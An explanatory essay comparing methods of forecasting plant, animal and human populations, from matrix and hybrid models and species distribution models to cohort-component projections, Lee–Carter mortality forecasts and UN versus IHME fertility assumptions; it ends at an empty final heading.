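The forecast errors seem to come from the rates rather than from the method of stepping a population forward. Suppose a population grows by 5% a year while botanists monitor it and then shrinks by 5% a year during a dry spell. After eight dry years, a forecast based on the monitoring-year rate is 2.2 times the true number, although the arithmetic is correct. The same matrix model would have given the right answer with the dry-year rates. Stepping does make the error compound, but a static regression fitted to the monitoring years would also have missed the effect of the drought unless its inputs included rainfall.

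Short studies also make the limits too narrow. According to *How do plant ecologists use matrix population models?*, most studies of plant populations use fewer than five matrices, each typically describing the change from one year to the next. A forecast based only on years without drought will not include any droughts.

An obvious remedy is to let survival and reproduction depend on the weather instead of fixing their rates, while still stepping the population forward in time. The forecaster then needs a longer record and a weather forecast. Adler, Byrne and Leiker (2013) note in *Can the past predict the future?* that few population models built on past weather have been tested experimentally. McEachern and colleagues conclude that making cautious decisions may be wiser than expecting precise forecasts.

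The 40% figure measures how well the limits reflected the real uncertainty, but not whether a simpler forecast, such as repeating the last count, would have been more accurate.

### The last count as a forecast

Ward, Holmes and colleagues (2014), in *Complexity is costly*, compared 49 forecasting models on 2,379 population records of fish, birds and mammals, each with at least 25 yearly values without gaps. They fitted every model to all but the last five values in each record and then forecast those five.

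Their error measure is the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the size of each forecast's miss by the average size of the year-to-year change in the data used for fitting. If a count changes by 10 a year on average and the forecast misses by 15, the scaled error is 1.5. The scaling makes it possible to average errors over populations of very different sizes.

The models ranged from trend lines and autoregressive models to neural networks and simplex projection, which forecasts from similar past episodes. None of them included births, deaths or any other stated cause of population change.

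For birds, mammals and marine fish, no model did clearly better than the forecast of no change. Simple autoregressive models and smooth curves through time did about as well as it did. Straight trend lines and neural networks were among the worst, which Ward and colleagues attribute to those models' forecasts not being tied to the last count.

Even estimating the average yearly change added more error than it removed. Suppose a population's yearly changes have a standard deviation of 20% and the forecaster has 20 yearly counts, which give 19 changes. The standard error of the estimated average change is 20% divided by √19, or about 4.6%. A random walk with drift, which uses this estimate, beats the no-change forecast at any horizon only if the true average change is larger than 4.6% a year. A population that shrinks at that rate halves in 15 years. The most accurate forecast for the next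 few years can therefore leave out a decline that a conservation agency would want to know about.

Salmon were the exception. Pink salmon spawn and die at two years old, so odd-year and even-year spawners form separate lines, and strong and weak runs can alternate. When they do, last year's count is a poor forecast of this year's. Autoregressive models were more accurate than repeating last year's count for pink, sockeye and chum salmon, and simplex projection did about as well for pink and sockeye. For these two species, forecasts two and four years ahead were as good as those one year ahead.

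Populations of large, long-lived fish and of birds high in the food chain were also easier to forecast, and simple fitted models had a small advantage for these populations.

Many animal populations tend to return to a normal level, which the no-change forecast does not account for. Johnson (2024), in *Weak signals, strong debates*, fitted 26 autoregressive models to 1,020 records and estimated that half of a typical disturbance disappears in three years. A forecaster who knew a population's normal level could use this estimate to predict that, five years after a disturbance, the population would be about two thirds of the way back to normal.

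But a few decades of counts give only a rough idea of the normal level. Johnson finds that the estimated long-run speed of return to that level depends almost entirely on the choice of model, and compares this to economists' dispute over unit roots. Johnson also cites Gebreyohannes and Houlahan's (2024) analysis of 16,000 records, in which including density dependence did not significantly improve predictions.

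### Following each plant or measuring the ground it covers

The records in these comparisons contain only totals. Data on individuals are much more expensive to collect, but they might improve forecasts. Tredennick, Hooten and Adler (2016), in *Do we need demographic data to forecast plant population dynamics?*, tested this with maps of 44 one-metre squares of Montana prairie. The maps, drawn every year from 1932 to 1945, show individual plants of four common grasses.

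The detailed model had separate regressions for survival, growth and the number of new plants. Survival and growth depended on a plant's size and on crowding by its neighbours. Tredennick and colleagues combined the three regressions into a step rule that works like a matrix but treats size as continuous. The simple model was a single autoregressive equation in which the share of ground a species covers next year depends on the share it covers now. For blue grama grass, the survival regression alone used 10,102 observations, while the simple model used 281 measurements of cover.

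Tredennick and colleagues left out one year at a time, fitted both models to the remaining years, and forecast the cover in each square one year ahead. The correlation between forecast and actual cover averaged 0.71 across all models and species. Without weather data, the two models' correlations did not differ significantly for any of the four grasses, and their mean absolute errors were similar.

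Adding rainfall and temperature improved the average accuracy for two grasses, blue grama and Sandberg bluegrass, by about the same amount in both models. For western wheatgrass, the detailed model beat the simple one when both used weather data, but only because the weather data made both models less accurate, and the simple one more so.

They also ran both models for several years without updating them and counted a forecast as useful while the correlation stayed above 0.5. For most species, the detailed model's correlation fell below 0.5 after one year, and the simple model's stayed above it for four years at most.

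These tests are easier than a true hindcast because a forecast for 1938 could use data from 1939 to 1945, and the multi-year runs used models fitted to the whole record. Lasting differences between squares probably also raise the correlation, since a square with a lot of grass one year will usually have a lot the next.

The result may not carry over to populations whose make-up matters more. Tredennick and colleagues note that no weather variable strongly helped one part of these grasses' life cycle while strongly harming another. If wet springs produced many seedlings but killed old plants, total cover might barely change for a year and then change a lot. The town of young and old people is an extreme case, because its latest total alone is not enough to forecast its future size.

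### Hybrid forecasts of flour beetles

Life stages matter a great deal to flour beetles. Adults and larvae eat eggs, and adults also eat pupae, so the numbers in each stage can swing widely. A standard mechanistic model uses two-week steps:

larvae(t+1) = b × adults(t) × e^(−c₁ × larvae(t) − c₂ × adults(t))

pupae(t+1) = (1 − m) × larvae(t)

adults(t+1) = pupae(t) × e^(−c₃ × adults(t)) + (1 − d) × adults(t)

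Here b is the birth rate, m and d are the death rates of larvae and adults, and the c's measure cannibalism. With published estimates of b = 6.598, c₁ = 0.01209 and c₂ = 0.01155, 40 adults would produce 264 larvae if there were no cannibalism. With cannibalism and 100 larvae already present, they produce only about 50.

Researchers tested this model on 21 laboratory populations and counted each stage every two weeks for 82 weeks. They set d to 0.96 and c₃ to one of seven values, with three populations at each value. A forecaster then had to estimate only b, c₁, c₂ and m.

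In *Hybrid Modeling and Prediction of Dynamical Systems*, Hamilton, Lloyd and Flores (2017) replaced the equation for larvae with forecasts from similar past episodes and kept the other two equations. The only rate left to estimate in this hybrid was m. They fitted the models to the first 74 weeks and forecast the last eight. The fitting needs starting guesses for the parameters, so they also varied how far off those guesses were.

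When the guesses were typically off by 80%, the full mechanistic model forecast much worse than the similar-episodes method. The hybrid, with equally bad guesses, forecast pupae and adults better than either method alone and about as well as the full model with guesses off by 50%. In simulations of the Lorenz system, the full model forecast best of the three when its guesses were off by only 20%. These results suggest that a hybrid is most useful when the forecaster trusts the form of the equations but knows little about their parameters.

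Lagergren, Reeder and colleagues, in *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification using a hybrid of mechanistic and non-mechanistic models*, added 20% counting error to the same beetle data and forecast 18 weeks ahead. They built six hybrids, one for each way of replacing one or two of the model's three equations. For every life stage, at least one hybrid beat both the full model and the similar-episodes method for the first four to six weeks, then did about as well as the full model. The full model forecast larvae better than the similar-episodes method for up to 12 weeks, but the results for pupae and adults were mixed.

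The best hybrid differed between life stages, and Lagergren and colleagues identified it from the same forecasts they were scoring. A forecaster choosing a hybrid in advance would probably have done a little worse. The experimental settings for each population also stayed constant, so the experiment tests how the methods handle large swings, not a changing environment.

### Places as a stand-in for time

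Climate change alters where species can live, and ecologists mostly forecast these changes with a static regression called a species distribution model. They record where a species lives today, fit a rule that predicts its presence from the local climate, and apply the rule to the climate projected for a future year such as 2070.

The method lets differences between places stand in for change over time. If a tree grows where the yearly average is 8 °C and not where it is 12 °C, the model forecasts that the tree will disappear from a region that warms from 8 to 12. This requires that

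- warmth itself keeps the tree out of the warmer regions, and not a competitor or the soil
- the tree already grows in most places that suit it
- the future climate resembles the climate of some place today
- the tree soon reaches places that become suitable.

A hindcast can make such a model look better than it is. *Climatic Associations of British Species Distributions Show Good Transferability in Time but Low Predictive Accuracy for Range Change* describes this problem in a test on British species. Suppose a species occupies 300 of 1,000 map squares, and over some decades it leaves 30 of them and moves into 30 others. A forecast that repeats the old map is right for 940 squares, or 94%, but misses every change.

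A stronger test applies the model to a new climate. Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive ability of a process‐based versus a correlative species distribution model*, used 664 Australian acacia and eucalypt species that people have introduced abroad, though only 46 had enough records there for the test. They compared MaxEnt, the most widely used static model of this kind, with two versions of a process-based model, which calculates how well a plant would grow from temperature, light, soil moisture and nitrogen. One version estimates how photosynthesis responds to the environment from the species' distribution map. The other takes this response from established equations and has eight fewer numbers to fit.

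The table gives the average AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen place with the species than to one without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Fitting data (664 species) | Records outside Australia (46 species) |
|---|---|---|
| MaxEnt | 0.986 | 0.612 |
| Growth model | 0.965 | 0.720 |
| Growth model with set photosynthesis equations | 0.964 | 0.754 |

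MaxEnt had the best fit but transferred worst to new regions. For the golden wreath wattle, *Acacia saligna*, it identified 69 of the 322 places outside Australia where the species now grows, while the two growth models identified 219 and 262.

Higgins and colleagues admit that the environmental data suited the growth model and that other MaxEnt settings might have done better. After Booth objected to their use of MaxEnt, Higgins, Larcombe and colleagues repeated the analysis with the climate variables Booth recommended and reached the same conclusion (*Transferability of correlative and process‐based species distribution models revisited*, 2021). The design may also have hurt MaxEnt because half of the places treated as lacking the species lay outside Australia, and a very flexible model could learn from them that foreign climates are unsuitable. All the models did rather poorly overseas,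 and the test involved a change of place, not of time.

### Twelve thousand years of European trees

In *Paleorecords Reveal Biological Mechanisms Crucial for Reliable Species Range Shift Projections*, Van der Meersch, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) ran a hindcast for beech, silver fir and three species of oak. They fitted models to the present, ran them from 12,000 years ago, and compared the results with fossil pollen, which shows where the trees grew.

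Five of the models were static regressions. The others were two process-based models, each in two versions. One simulates the timing of a tree's yearly cycle and the damage from frost and drought, and the other simulates a tree's use of carbon and water. The "expert" versions took their parameter values mainly from measurements of trees. The "fitted" versions took theirs from present-day maps of where the trees grow, as the static regressions did, so any advantage they had over the regressions came from their equations and not from better data.

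The nine models calculated only which places suit a tree. The same migration program then spread the trees from places they already occupied, updating the suitable area every 250 years. Every forecast therefore had a state, the area the trees occupied, and the comparison tests only each model's rule for turning climate into suitability.

Van der Meersch and colleagues scored the maps by the Sørensen index, which is twice the number of correctly predicted presences divided by that same number plus all the errors. If the pollen shows a tree at 100 sites, and a model finds 60 of them and wrongly adds 20 more, the score is 120/(120 + 40 + 20), or 0.67. Scores fell as the climate became less like that of the twentieth century, with these slopes on a logistic scale:

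| Models | Slope | Approximate score after a 0.2 rise in climate difference, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Static regressions | −11.0 | 0.10 |
| Process-based, fitted | −6.07 | 0.23 |
| Process-based, expert | −4.44 | 0.29 |

The climate difference runs from 0 (the same climate) to 1 (no overlap). The static regressions did significantly worse than both kinds of process-based model for the period before about 8,200 years ago, but didn't differ significantly from either for the period since.

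Most of the gap arose in the first few centuries of the simulation, when the climate differed from the twentieth century's about as much as projections suggest it will by 2100. The static models often placed the trees in the wrong starting areas, and the migration program carried these errors forward for thousands of years. When Van der Meersch and colleagues started the migration 11,500 years ago or later, the two kinds of model did equally well. The researchers had no pollen evidence to check the starting maps directly, and the past climate came from a simulation. None of the nine models got deciduous oaks to Britain before the sea cut it off.

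### Species that can't keep up

A good rule for identifying places that suit a species doesn't show whether the species will reach them in time. To study this, ecologists use virtual species, which are simulated plants or animals whose true numbers they know.

Zurell, Thuiller and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting species range dynamics*, simulated a plant community under climate change and fitted five kinds of model to data sampled from it. The models ranged from static regressions, through hybrids that added dispersal or a population model to a static regression, to a dynamical model that estimated population growth, dispersal and the effect of climate together.

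All the models with some dynamics forecast the ranges under climate change considerably better than the plain regressions, but none was clearly the best. Each process added to a dynamical model can introduce errors, and when the simulated community had more complicated interactions, the simplest hybrids, which included only dispersal, were often the most reliable.

Keuth, Fritz and Zurell (2026), in *Models used for Red List assessments underestimate climate-related extinction risk*, examined how much this matters in practice. The Red List is the International Union for Conservation of Nature's classification of species by extinction risk. Its guidelines let assessors estimate population loss from the habitat loss that a static model forecasts, on the assumption that the two are proportional.

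Keuth and colleagues simulated 16 virtual species in three artificial landscapes. All the species died out within 90 years of climate change. Half of them lived at the cold edge of the landscape, where their ranges could only contract. The others lived in the middle and first shifted towards the cold edge. The static models fitted the ranges before climate change very well, with an average AUC of 0.95. The table shows the average number of years before a species qualified for each threat category, judged either by its true population size or by the static model's forecast of habitat loss.

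| Category | Shifting: true numbers | Shifting: static model | Contracting: true numbers | Contracting: static model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 1.9 | 10.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Endangered | 6.7 | 12.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Critically endangered | 14.2 | 25.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 |

For the shifting species, the static model counted newly suitable land as habitat even though many species hadn't reached it. Their numbers fell faster than their forecast habitat, so the warning came up to 11 years late. The warning was timely for species that dispersed far and grew fast enough to keep up with the climate. Contracting species lost the thinly populated edges of their range first, so their numbers fell more slowly than their habitat until about half the habitat was gone, and then collapsed. The static model was slightly too pessimistic at first for these species, which did no harm.

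Keuth and colleagues also added simple dispersal assumptions to the static models, but this made no difference. The result contrasts with the success of simple hybrids in the earlier simulations and suggests that the benefit depends on how the modeller represents dispersal or on the simulated world.

A dynamical model can also give a late warning, depending on which of its results assessors use. The guidelines allow them to classify a species by its probability of extinction. Keuth and colleagues calculated this probability from the simulation itself, so the model was exactly right. Even so, species qualified for the two higher threat categories considerably later than they did by their true numbers, in some cases as much as 20 generations later. The probability of extinction can stay low until few individuals are left, so falling numbers give an earlier warning.

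Ecologists have rarely checked dynamical range models against real changes over time, according to a review of the field, *The predictive performance of process-explicit range change models remains largely untested*.

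## The record of human population projections

Forecasts of human populations have a longer public record than forecasts of trees or beetles. The United Nations has projected the populations of the world and its countries since the 1950s, and the World Bank and many national statistical offices also publish projections. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz compared 1,000 population forecasts with the later outcomes. In *Can Knowledge Improve Forecasts?* (1982), he wrote that the forecasts left "ample room for improvement".

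Most official forecasts use the cohort-component method, a fuller version of the step rule for the town of young and old people.

### One step of the method

The state is the number of men and women at each age. To move it forward by one period, the forecaster

1. moves each cohort up to the next age group
2. subtracts the people who die along the way, using a death rate for each age and sex
3. adds the migrants who arrive and subtracts those who leave
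4. multiplies the number of women at each childbearing age by the birth rate for that age, and puts the surviving babies into the youngest group.

Forecasters calculate births and deaths by multiplying a rate by the number of people who could give birth or die. They can't do this for immigration because nobody can define the group of people who might immigrate, as de Beer explains in *Dealing with uncertainty in population forecasting* (2000). They therefore usually enter immigration as a fixed count.

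An invented country has 860,000 people, and each projection step covers 20 years. In each step 99% of people under 20 survive, as do 98% of those aged 20 to 39, 85% of those aged 40 to 59, and none of those over 60. Migration adds 20,000 people to the 20–39 group. Women have 1.5 children on average, all while they are aged 20 to 39. That group includes 120,000 women at the start of the first step and 109,000 at the end, an average of 114,500, so they have about 114,500 × 1.5 = 172,000 children, of whom 170,000 survive. The table is in thousands.

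| Age | Today | In 20 years | In 40 years | In 40 years, with 1.8 children per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19 | 200 | 170 | 151 | 196 |
| 20–39 | 240 | 218 | 188 | 222 |
| 40–59 | 260 | 235 | 214 | 214 |
| 60–79 | 160 | 221 | 200 | 200 |
| Total | 860 | 844 | 753 | 832 |

The forecast for people over 40 is the same in the last two columns because everyone in those groups is already alive today. The forecast for people under 20 depends almost entirely on the birth rate. It differs by 30% between the two columns, although the birth rates differ by only 20%, because errors in the rate compound once the extra children have children of their own.

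Real populations turn over slowly too. In 1998 the World Bank expected about half of the people then alive to still be alive in 2050. Lutz and Goldstein (2004), in *How to Deal with Uncertainty in Population Forecasting?*, call the ageing of Europe virtually certain for this reason. Its extent is less certain. About 20% of Western Europeans were over 60 at the time, and a forecast the paper cites gave an 80% chance that the share in 2050 would be between 29% and 43%.

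Population models with wide age groups can move people up too early, an error modellers call cohort blending. A model with five-year age groups and one-year steps might move a fifth of each group up every year. If all 1,000 people in the 20–24 group are exactly 20, it puts 200 of them in the 25–29 group a year later, when none of them is older than 21. Zabawa and Mielczarek, in *An Attempt to Replace System Dynamics with Discrete Rate Modeling*, avoid this by tracking single years of age inside each wider group. Their simulation of the region around Wrocław, Poland, from 2006 to 2019 differed from the real counts by an average of 3.2% across 36 age and sex groups. It did worst for men over 85, whose number it overestimated by 23% in 2019. The researchers had no data on ages within that open-ended group, and death rates rise steeply with age.

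### How far off past projections were

In 1958 the UN projected a world population of 6.28 billion for the year 2000. Four decades later it estimated that year's population at 6.06 billion, so the projection was 3.6% too high. A forecast of no change from 1958 would have given about 2.9 billion, less than half the true number. According to the US National Academies' *The Accuracy of Past Projections*, the largest error for 2000 in the UN's later world projections was 7%, in the 1968 projection.

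Population projections are more accurate for the world than for single countries, because countries that grew faster than projected offset countries that grew more slowly, and migration cancels out in the world total. The table gives the average size of the error in ten sets of UN and World Bank projections made between 1974 and 1992. The 10- and 20-year figures are calculated from the reported rise of about 2.5 points every five years. The last column shows how much of the error came from a wrong starting count.

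| Horizon | Average country error | Share due to the starting count |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | under 5% | at least 60% |
| 10 years | about 7% | about 40% |
| 20 years | about 12% | about 20% |
| 30 years | 17% | about 10% |

Projections can start from population counts that are badly wrong. Nigeria's 1991 census led the UN to cut its estimate of the country's population by almost 30%, which meant the earlier projections were too high at every age. Projections are also less accurate for small countries than for large ones. The average error in 20-year projections was 19% for countries with fewer than a million people and 4% for those with more than 100 million.

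Population projections can be wrong even for people already born. For the major world regions, projections of people between about 15 and 64 were within 2%. But 15-year projections for Europe and North America combined had 12% too many children under five and 12% too few people over 80. The children had not been born when forecasters made the projections, and birth rates fell further than expected. The people over 80 were already past 65, and forecasters counted them correctly but assumed that too many would die. Taiwan's projection of its population over 85 carries the same risk.

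Errors in fertility explain three to four times as much of the error in projected country populations as errors in mortality do, and errors in migration explain at least as much as errors in fertility. Projections got the direction of net migration right only 60% of the time. They missed the sudden flows of workers to the oil states, so 25-year projections for the Middle East and North Africa were off by almost 25% on average.

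Population projections became more accurate at first. Keyfitz found that errors in the UN's projections from the late 1960s were about two thirds as large as those in its projections from the late 1950s. According to the National Academies, accuracy at a given forecast horizon has improved little since the 1970s.

### Simple extrapolation against the full method

An average error of 12% after 20 years is hard to judge without another method to compare it with. In the 1990s demographers argued over whether much simpler methods would have been as accurate, and the journal *Mathematical Population Studies* published a special issue on the question in 1995. Stanley Smith, who produced Florida's official projections, responded by reviewing the evidence in *Further thoughts on simplicity and complexity in population projection models* (Smith, 1997).

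The simple methods mostly take the latest total and add the same number of people each year, or the same percentage. The second of these is

N(t+1) = r × N(t)

where N is the population and r its recent growth factor. This is itself a dynamical model, one whose state is a single number. The dispute was therefore mostly about how much detail a state needs.

Smith found seven studies that compared simple with complex methods for projecting total population, and six showed no advantage for complexity. Stoto (1983) compared the UN's five- and ten-year projections for 24 world regions with projections that assumed constant percentage growth. The constant-growth projections were almost unbiased, and their errors were the same size as the UN's or smaller. Long (1995) found that constant percentage growth usually beat the US Census Bureau's own national projections at horizons of 5 to 20 years. In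 the largest test, Smith and Sincich (1992) compared four simple techniques with the Census Bureau's method, an autoregressive model, and two models driven by economic conditions, using data for the American states. The differences were small and statistically insignificant for almost every starting year and horizon.

The exception was Keyfitz's comparison, in which the UN's projections from the late 1950s were more accurate than constant growth. Keyfitz based the constant rate on 1950–55 alone, and short base periods make long extrapolations less accurate. When he used the projected rate for 1955–60 instead, most of the UN's advantage disappeared.

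Andrei Rogers, whose essay opened the special issue, found it hard to accept that simple models outperform complex ones. Merging groups with different growth rates is known to bias a forecast. Suppose two regions have 100,000 people each, and one stays the same size while the other grows by 3% a year. After 30 years they have 343,000 people in total. A forecaster who sees only the total at the start observes growth of 1.5% a year and projects 313,000, which is 9% too low. Rogers also argued that forecasts are hard to compare fairly, because the result depends on more than the models. A method that assumes steady growth, for instance, will look good in decades when growth was steady. In the same issue, Dennis Ahlburg thought it too early to say which kind of model was better, or in what circumstances, and suggested combining them.

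Smith replied that the question was whether simple models were any worse, since they took far fewer resources to run, and that few demographers had ever claimed they were better. The merging bias is real, but it appears when the rates are known and constant. In the studies the rates were neither known nor constant, and for states and counties the largest unknown was migration, which a finer breakdown by age does little to predict. However, the evidence covers only horizons of 5 to 20 years, and constant percentage growth overshoots badly in places that have just grown fast.

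Results from other fields are similar. Green and Armstrong (2015) reviewed 97 comparisons of simple and complex forecasting methods in 32 papers and found no paper in which the balance of evidence favoured the complex methods.

The case for following cohorts is much stronger for age groups. Suppose a country had 900,000 people in their twenties in 2010 and 1,050,000 in 2020. Constant growth gives 1,225,000 for 2030. But the people who will be in their twenties in 2030 were aged 10 to 19 in 2020, and if there were only 900,000 of them, the forecast is impossible without mass immigration. Long found much larger errors for constant growth than for the Census Bureau's method at ages 15–19 and 60–64, though he used growth rates from a single year.

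Smith preferred a simple method that Hamilton and Perry published in 1962. The forecaster divides the number of people in their twenties today by the number in their teens ten years ago. If that ratio is 1,050,000 to 1,000,000, or 1.05, and there are 900,000 teenagers today, the forecast is 945,000 people in their twenties ten years from now. The ratio reflects both deaths and migration, so the method needs only two censuses and a separate rule for young children. Unlike methods that project only the total population, it carries the age structure forward. Smith suggested testing it but reported no results of his own.

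### Why causes helped so little

Models that included economic causes forecast no better than extrapolation in any of the three studies Smith found that compared them. Keyfitz had asked why, given the thousands of journal articles on population. Demographers knew a great deal about why birth rates fall but used almost none of it in their forecasts.

His main answer is timing. According to the theory of the demographic transition, death rates fall as a country modernises and birth rates follow later. The theory does not give the length of the delay. The fall in fertility that took 60 years in the United States might take 20 in a country going through it now, but a forecaster also needs to know the year it starts. Mexico's birth rate stayed high for years despite fairly high income, schooling and urbanisation.

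Forecasting from causes requires forecasting the causes too. A study by Heer linked lower fertility to literacy and falling infant mortality, but those two are not easy to predict either, and their effect probably begins only past some threshold that is hard to estimate. Heer compared countries at one time to infer what happens within a country over time, which is the same shortcut as using warm places to stand in for a warmer future. Other causes, such as parents' ambition for their children, can't be measured apart from the small families they are supposed to explain.

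The causes of falling fertility also changed. In many rich countries fertility fell steadily from about 1870 to 1935, and forecasters could safely assume each year that the decline would continue. Births then rose for two decades before falling again. Keyfitz reports Philippe Ariès's view that the first decline came from parents investing in a few children, and the second from adults wanting more freedom for themselves.

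Keyfitz concluded that demographers could no more be blamed for inaccurate 20-year population forecasts than geologists could for failing to predict an earthquake. But he thought demographers should warn the public how large their errors were likely to be.

### Forecasting death rates

Since the method is bookkeeping, a forecast is only as good as the rates that go into it. *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting* (Booth and Tickle, 2008) distinguishes three types of mortality forecast, based on expert opinion, known causes such as smoking, or extrapolation.

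Experts have been too cautious almost everywhere. British actuaries, for example, long multiplied today's death rate at each age by a reduction factor

L + (1 − L) × (1 − f)^(t/n)

where t is the number of years ahead, L is a floor that the experts choose, and f is the share of the total decline they expect within n years. With L = 0.4 and half the decline in 20 years, the death rate falls to 70% of today's after 20 years, 55% after 40 and 47.5% after 60. If it simply kept falling at the pace of the first 20 years, it would be at 34% after 60. The floor builds in a slowdown, and the slowdown mostly didn't come. Official forecasts in the United States, Britain and Australia all underestimated the gains in life expectancy.

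The best-known extrapolation is the model that Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter published in 1992:

log m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x)k(t)

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and log is the natural logarithm. The term a(x) is the average of the log rate at that age over the record. The index k(t) is one number per year for the general level of mortality, and b(x) measures how strongly age x responds when k moves. The forecaster estimates all three from a table of past rates. Only k changes with time, and it follows a random walk with drift:

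k(t+1) = k(t) + d + ε(t)

Suppose k falls by 0.4 a year, or 10 over 25 years. If b is 0.08 for young children, their log death rate falls by 0.8, so their death rate falls by 55%. If b is 0.02 for people over 85, their death rate falls by 18%. With yearly shocks of 0.6, the typical error in k is 3 after 25 years, and it keeps growing because k has a unit root.

The estimated drift d is the last value of k minus the first, divided by the number of years between them. A bad influenza winter in the final year therefore raises both the forecast's starting point and its drift. If it raises the last k by 1 in a 50-year record, the forecast for 25 years later is too high by 1 from the starting point and by another 0.5 from the drift.

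Booth and Tickle judge Lee–Carter, and especially its later variants, successful in accuracy. They also report Bell's 1997 finding that a separate random walk with drift for each age did at least as well. The two methods give nearly the same central forecast because Lee–Carter also gives each age its own constant rate of decline, b(x) × d. Lee–Carter's shared index, however, makes all ages have good and bad years together. If the ages varied independently, their errors would cancel when the forecaster computed life expectancy, and the range of uncertainty would be too narrow.

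The model's weak point is that it keeps b(x) fixed. If progress shifts from saving children to saving the old, a b(x) estimated from earlier data will understate how many people reach 90. Extrapolating the death rate separately at each age has the same problem, and over long horizons it can produce implausible age patterns. For example, if the death rate is 1% at 60 and 1.5% at 65, but falls by 1% a year at 60 and by 3% a year at 65, the forecast for 50 years later will show a lower death rate at 65 than at 60.

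Extrapolation works for mortality because past trends have been so regular. Even a straight line fitted to life expectancy has been accurate over long periods. Extrapolation fails when mortality departs from its trend, as with the deaths of young men from AIDS, the swings in Russian mortality, and the Australian standstill of the 1960s.

### Forecasting births

Birth rates have no such regularity. Demographers usually summarise them by the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years and current birth rates at each age stayed the same. In Lutz and Goldstein's collection, Nico Keilman and Dinh Quang Pham note that this series is usually non-stationary in industrial countries, so the range of a fitted model's forecasts becomes extremely wide after some decades.

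Forecasters then narrow the range by judgement. An American forecast limited fertility to between 0 and 4 children per woman. For the Netherlands, a time series model gave a 95% range of 0.6 to 2.8 in 2050, which forecasters cut to 1.1 to 2.3 after looking separately at first, second and later births. Even the narrower range allows for very different population sizes. With low mortality, a generation replaces itself at about 2.1 children per woman, so at 1.1 each generation is about half the size of the one before, and at 2.3 it is about a tenth larger.

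Statistical offices long handled uncertainty in their projections by publishing high and low variants without probabilities. Keyfitz thought such variants added little. Adding them across countries is also misleading. If two unrelated countries each have a 10% chance of exceeding their high variant, the chance that both do is 1%, yet the sum of the two high variants looks like an ordinary high variant for the pair.

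The number of children women will have is easier to forecast once they have had most of them. Suppose women born in 1990 have had 1.50 children each by the age of 35. If they follow the latest rates for older women, they will have another 0.25 and finish with 1.75. A forecaster who thinks that births after 35 are becoming more common might add 0.30 and get 1.80. The two forecasts differ by about 3%. Women who are now 20 have had very few children so far, so their forecast depends almost entirely on the method.

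Bohk-Ewald, Li and Myrskylä (2018) tested 20 methods of completing a cohort's fertility in this way, from carrying the latest rates forward to elaborate Bayesian models that combine the data with prior information. The title of their paper, *Forecast accuracy hardly improves with method complexity when completing cohort fertility*, summarizes the result. Smith found the same pattern for total population, although here every method benefited from following real cohorts.

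### Schooling or the shape of past declines

The UN's 2019 revision projected a world population of 10.9 billion in 2100. In 2020 the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre in Seattle, projected 8.8 billion, after a peak of 9.7 billion in 2064. Both used the cohort-component method, and their results differed mainly because they projected different fertility rates, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported in *World Population in 2100 Could be 2 Billion Below UN Projections*.

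The UN models how fertility changes over time. Where fertility is still high, its expected rate of decline depends on its current level. It falls slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as it nears two children per woman. The UN estimates this pattern from the past declines of all countries. After the decline ends, an autoregressive model moves fertility toward a long-run average, so the forecasts show very low fertility rising somewhat.

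That rule can fail in the same way as any model that returns to a fixed average. Suppose a country has 1.2 births per woman, its assumed long-run average is 1.75, and the forecast closes a tenth of the remaining gap every five years. After 75 years the forecast is 1.64. If the country has in fact settled at 1.2, that is 36% too high.

IHME modeled the number of children women have by age 50 as an effect of how many years of schooling they have had and whether those who want contraception can get it. Schooling and access to contraception are both rising in the countries with the most births, so IHME forecasts a faster fall in fertility there than the UN does. This design is defensible because, as De Beer points out, birth rates within each level of education may be steadier than the average rate.

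Forecasting births from schooling and contraception raises objections that Keyfitz had made decades before. The forecaster has to predict both inputs for 80 years and assume that their link with births will stay the same. The model also helps least in countries where most women already have both. Two such countries can have fertility rates of 1.2 and 1.7 births per woman, and neither input explains the difference. The UN's approach doesn't need those predictions or that assumption, but it can't show what would happen if a government built more schools.

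The UN has since moved towards the lower figure. Its 2019 revision had no peak before 2100, according to Voronoi, a data graphics site, and its 2022 revision put the peak at about 10.4 billion in 2086. The United Nations (2024) now expects a peak of 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a population of 10.2 billion in 2100. The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), which the division still lists as its latest revision, puts the chance of a peak within this century at 80%, compared with about 30% a decade earlier.

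Recent births have been lower again. In August 2026 the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick estimated that world fertility was probably already below replacement, in an abstract that Marginal Revolution reprinted in *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Their model projects that world population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet 红星新闻 (Red Star News, 2026).

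| Forecast | Peak | Population in 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| UN, 2019 | none before 2100 | 10.9 billion |
| IHME, 2020 | 9.7 billion in 2064 | 8.8 billion |
| UN, 2022 | 10.4 billion in 2086 | about 10.4 billion |
| UN, 2024 | 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s | 10.2 billion |
| Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick, 2026 | 9 billion in 2056 | – |

From 2019 to 2024, the UN's projection for 2100 fell about a third of the way to IHME's. That supports IHME's view that the UN's projection was too high, as the UN's projections usually were in the twentieth century. It is weaker support for IHME's account of the causes. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that the recent fall in births is concentrated in poor and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women, and that none of the usual explanations fits this pattern. If births are falling fast among women with little schooling, the link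 between schooling and births is changing, and a forecast that assumes a fixed link will be too high. A peak of 9 billion would also be well below IHME's.

The 2026 forecast also makes a fixed assumption, that each country's current fertility trend will continue. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick separate fertility in 236 countries since 1950 into a common part and a trend for each country. The common part peaked in 1978, and 219 of the country trends are now falling, with none levelling off. Extending these trends is reasonable for the near future, but a forecaster in 1935 would have had equally good grounds to expect the fertility decline in rich countries to continue.

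A population can keep growing after fertility falls below replacement because large cohorts born when birth rates were higher are still reaching childbearing age. Demographers call this effect momentum. More than two thirds of people already live in countries with fertility below replacement, but the UN projects that the world's population will grow until the 2080s, largely because of momentum (Economics Observatory, *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy?*).

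### Simulating people for pensions and health

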